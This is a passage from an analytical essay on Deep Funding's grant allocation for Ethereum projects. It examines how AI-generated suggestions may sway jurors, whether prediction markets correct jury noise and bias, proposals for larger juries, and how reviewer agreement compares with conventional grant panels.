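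Contest organisers make a similar choice when they divide verdicts between training data and the final test. One team in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* complained that some jurors' verdicts were split very differently from the fixed proportions the trial's organisers had promised for each juror. The team did not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, but if one juror's verdicts fall mostly in the test set, a model that suits that juror has a better chance of winning.

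### Suggestions from a contestant's models

For each pair of core projects, Verdict showed jurors an AI model's opinion about which was worth more, by how much and why. Niemerg wanted to give jurors a sense of scale that they could accept or reject. An earlier version, meant to imitate individual jurors, had favoured whichever project came first and repeatedly gave multipliers of 5. Niemerg therefore based the suggestions on weights that Gasquez had produced, and told the language model to disagree with those weights less than 10% of the time.

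The same weights also shaped the project summaries, the feature that jurors praised most. Niemerg told the language model each project's rank before it wrote the summary, so that it wouldn't describe a minor tool in the same terms as a major one. Jurors who ignored the explicit suggestions could therefore still be influenced by the ranking through the summaries.

Gasquez's weights appear to come from language models comparing projects two at a time, the method he used in the trial. Other contestants could download these weights, and one reported in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that they had fed them into a model as 12 inputs. Gasquez also entered GG24's contest, with a new method that again relied partly on weights from AI agents. An AI model's answer could therefore influence a juror, be recorded as a human verdict, and then earn points for models that had already given the same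 answer. Niemerg invited other builders to supply suggestions, but none had done so by the time of writing.

Even mild influence could decide a contest. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but only A resembles the source of the suggestions. The jury judges 50 pairs on which the models disagree. If jurors accept the suggestion one time in five and otherwise side with each model equally often, A wins 60% of the pairs on average and would come out ahead about 90% of the time.

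GG24's dependency verdicts give some idea of how closely jurors follow such advice. The app filled in suggested weights, and maintainers corrected perhaps four to seven of them. One maintainer told Niemerg that a dependency deserved much more weight because of upcoming protocol work that the AI had no information about. The maintainers were willing to override the AI's suggestions, but they knew the software well, and most had an operator with them. A juror working alone on two unfamiliar projects would probably rely more on the suggestion.

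The suggestions still seem to have shaped the result. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the person who built the three-minute baseline reports that a dependency's position in the AI's list accounted for 60% of the importance the model gave to all its inputs. Either the AI had the order roughly right and the maintainers adjusted the amounts, or the maintainers copied its order. Several maintainers told Niemerg that the AI had correctly identified the most important dependencies, but they had already seen its list.

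An organiser could separate the two explanations by hiding the suggestions in a randomly chosen half of the comparisons. With 100 comparisons in each half, a rise in agreement with the AI from 65% without the suggestions to 80% with them would be detectable, but a rise to 70% could easily be chance. Until someone runs such a test, it would be safer for the foundation to give jurors plain factual summaries written by a model that hasn't seen any contestant's ranking.

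### Whether a market corrects the jury

Yeung and colleagues call their market a "denoisifier" of the jury's scores, because traders can't predict accidents such as which jurors see which pairs, so their prices don't reflect them. If the foundation sets grants by market price, a juror who enters an extreme answer such as 999 changes the traders' profits but not the grants. This is better than paying projects directly from a small jury's verdicts, as long as the traders' own mistakes are smaller than the error they remove.

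A funder can compare the market's accuracy with the jury's by dividing the jurors at random into two groups and calculating weights from each. If each group's random error has variance σ² and the traders' error has variance τ², the average squared gap between the two groups is 2σ², and the average squared gap between the price and either group is σ² + τ². If the prices are closer to each group than the groups are to each other, the market is more accurate than either half of the jury. Deep Funding's operators could run this test with the verdicts and closing prices from their trial, but they don't appear to have published one.

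GG24 gives only a hint about whether the jury is a sound standard. Ash submitted weights based only on market prices, which had an error of 0.388 on the public leaderboard. Ash's later entries reduced the error to 0.250 before the organisers published the jury's weights. That suggests the traders had missed something predictable about the jury, although Ash could also learn from the leaderboard's scores, which reflected the jury's accidental errors too.

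The market's effect on any bias the jurors share depends on whether traders can predict it. Yeung and colleagues' remedy of hiding the jurors' identities works only while traders have no other way to learn what jurors like. An entrant called i-anasop reported in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that a project's centrality in the network of dependencies correlated slightly negatively (−0.13) with the weight the jury gave it. Jurors preferred the programs that run Ethereum and the documents that specify it. They gave only moderate weight to blst, a cryptography library that 26 of the other projects depend on.

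That could be good judgment, or jurors may undervalue software they don't see. A trader doesn't have to decide which. Suppose blst deserves 2% of the money but juries reliably give it 1.5%. A trader who buys at 2% because it is the right figure loses a quarter of the stake. The payouts reveal the verdicts even if nobody publishes them, so after a round or two that trader will learn to pay 1.5% or stop trading.

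Publishing the jury's verdicts helps traders learn its preferences faster. The organisers have released verdicts from both the trial and GG24 and plan to release more, with good reason, because outsiders can't check a secret jury. But a market whose traders can study the last jury's preferences will reproduce those preferences and no longer correct them.

Gasquez raises a more basic question about the core projects. If the jury has made enough comparisons to link them all, why not use those comparisons to set the projects' funding and skip the market? The foundation has good reason to use a market, because its jury will never read 950 of the applications. Where the jury can cover every project, the market is worth its cost only if it is more accurate than the jury's verdicts.

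### More jurors and better questions

Supporters accept many of these criticisms and want to improve the jury. More verdicts would reduce random error, but halving it would require four times as many. The original app took about nine months to collect roughly 650 comparisons, so at that pace collecting enough would take about three years.

Niemerg suggests that it would be faster to require each of the 98 projects to supply at least one person who completes the evaluation before the project can receive any money. That would produce about 980 comparisons, compared with the 200 in the operators' report, and the jurors would know the field well but have money at stake. Each project would appear in about 20 comparisons. If a project's own juror got it into three of them and each time gave it five times the rating of an equal rival, its weight would rise by about 27%. Organisers could exclude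 jurors from comparisons that involve their own projects, but the team behind one Ethereum client could still mark down a competing client.

Gasquez would instead ask jurors only which project is better, not how many times better, filter out unreliable jurors, and choose the pairs that would give the organisers the most information. GG24's operators also considered dropping the multiplier, but kept it because they feared that jurors' answers would otherwise spread the money too evenly, which would reward anyone who split one project into several. Asking only which project is better also gives a tiny difference that every juror notices the same weight as an enormous one.

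Gasquez proposes fixing the amounts in advance and using the jury only to rank the projects. Under Zipf's law, a common pattern, second place gets half as much as first, third place gets a third, and so on. With 98 projects and $350,000, first place would get about $68,000 and second about $34,000. If the top two projects were similar and the jury ranked them in the wrong order, it would misdirect about $34,000. Whoever chose the pattern would also have made a large part of the funding decision before any juror voted.

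Yeung and colleagues suggest separating the people who research a project from those who judge it, and prioritising scores on which specialists and generalists agree. Gasquez would give jurors public reputations, perhaps based on how close they come to the final result, though he notes that this would push them towards the average. Public reputations also conflict with the plan to hide jurors' identities from traders. A funder could publish the names after each round, but traders would then know the likely tastes of anyone who served again.

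### How conventional grant panels compare

The alternative to a noisy jury is often an equally noisy panel. Thelwall and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.24 between individual reviewers' scores at two British research councils. If scores are normally distributed, two reviewers whose scores have a correlation of ρ will put a random pair of applications in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The table uses that formula and assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, so averaging several reviewers' scores reduces the error.

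| Reviewers averaged on each panel | Correlation between two such panels | Chance that they put two applications in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 77% |

On this rough comparison, Deep Funding's jurors, who agreed on 60% to 63% of core projects, did about as well as individual grant reviewers or slightly better. Their task was easier in one respect, because they were judging established software rather than plans for future work. A conventional panel gains some reliability by having several people score every application, although averaging their scores can't remove a preference they all share.

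Deep Funding also ran something like a conventional panel when five reviewers judged the trial contestants' written accounts. According to the feedback in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, one reviewer's top five were the five that won the main prizes, while another's included only three of them. If both had picked at random from the 17 accounts with published feedback, they would have shared one or two. One reviewer left a winning account out of the top five because the method seemed overfitted to the problem, while another thought it might deserve second place.

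Noise is therefore a weak reason to prefer a panel to a model chosen by a jury, and shared bias is a stronger one. A panel's random errors hurt different applicants each time, and a rejected applicant may do better with other reviewers next year. But a model that has learned the jury's dislike of theoretical work will apply it to all 950 unread applications, and again the following year. The foundation could check for such biases by having a second jury, from different fields, read some of the same 50 applications. If the two juries disagree with each other as often as they disagree with model A, tuning A further to the first jury's verdicts won't make it a better judge.
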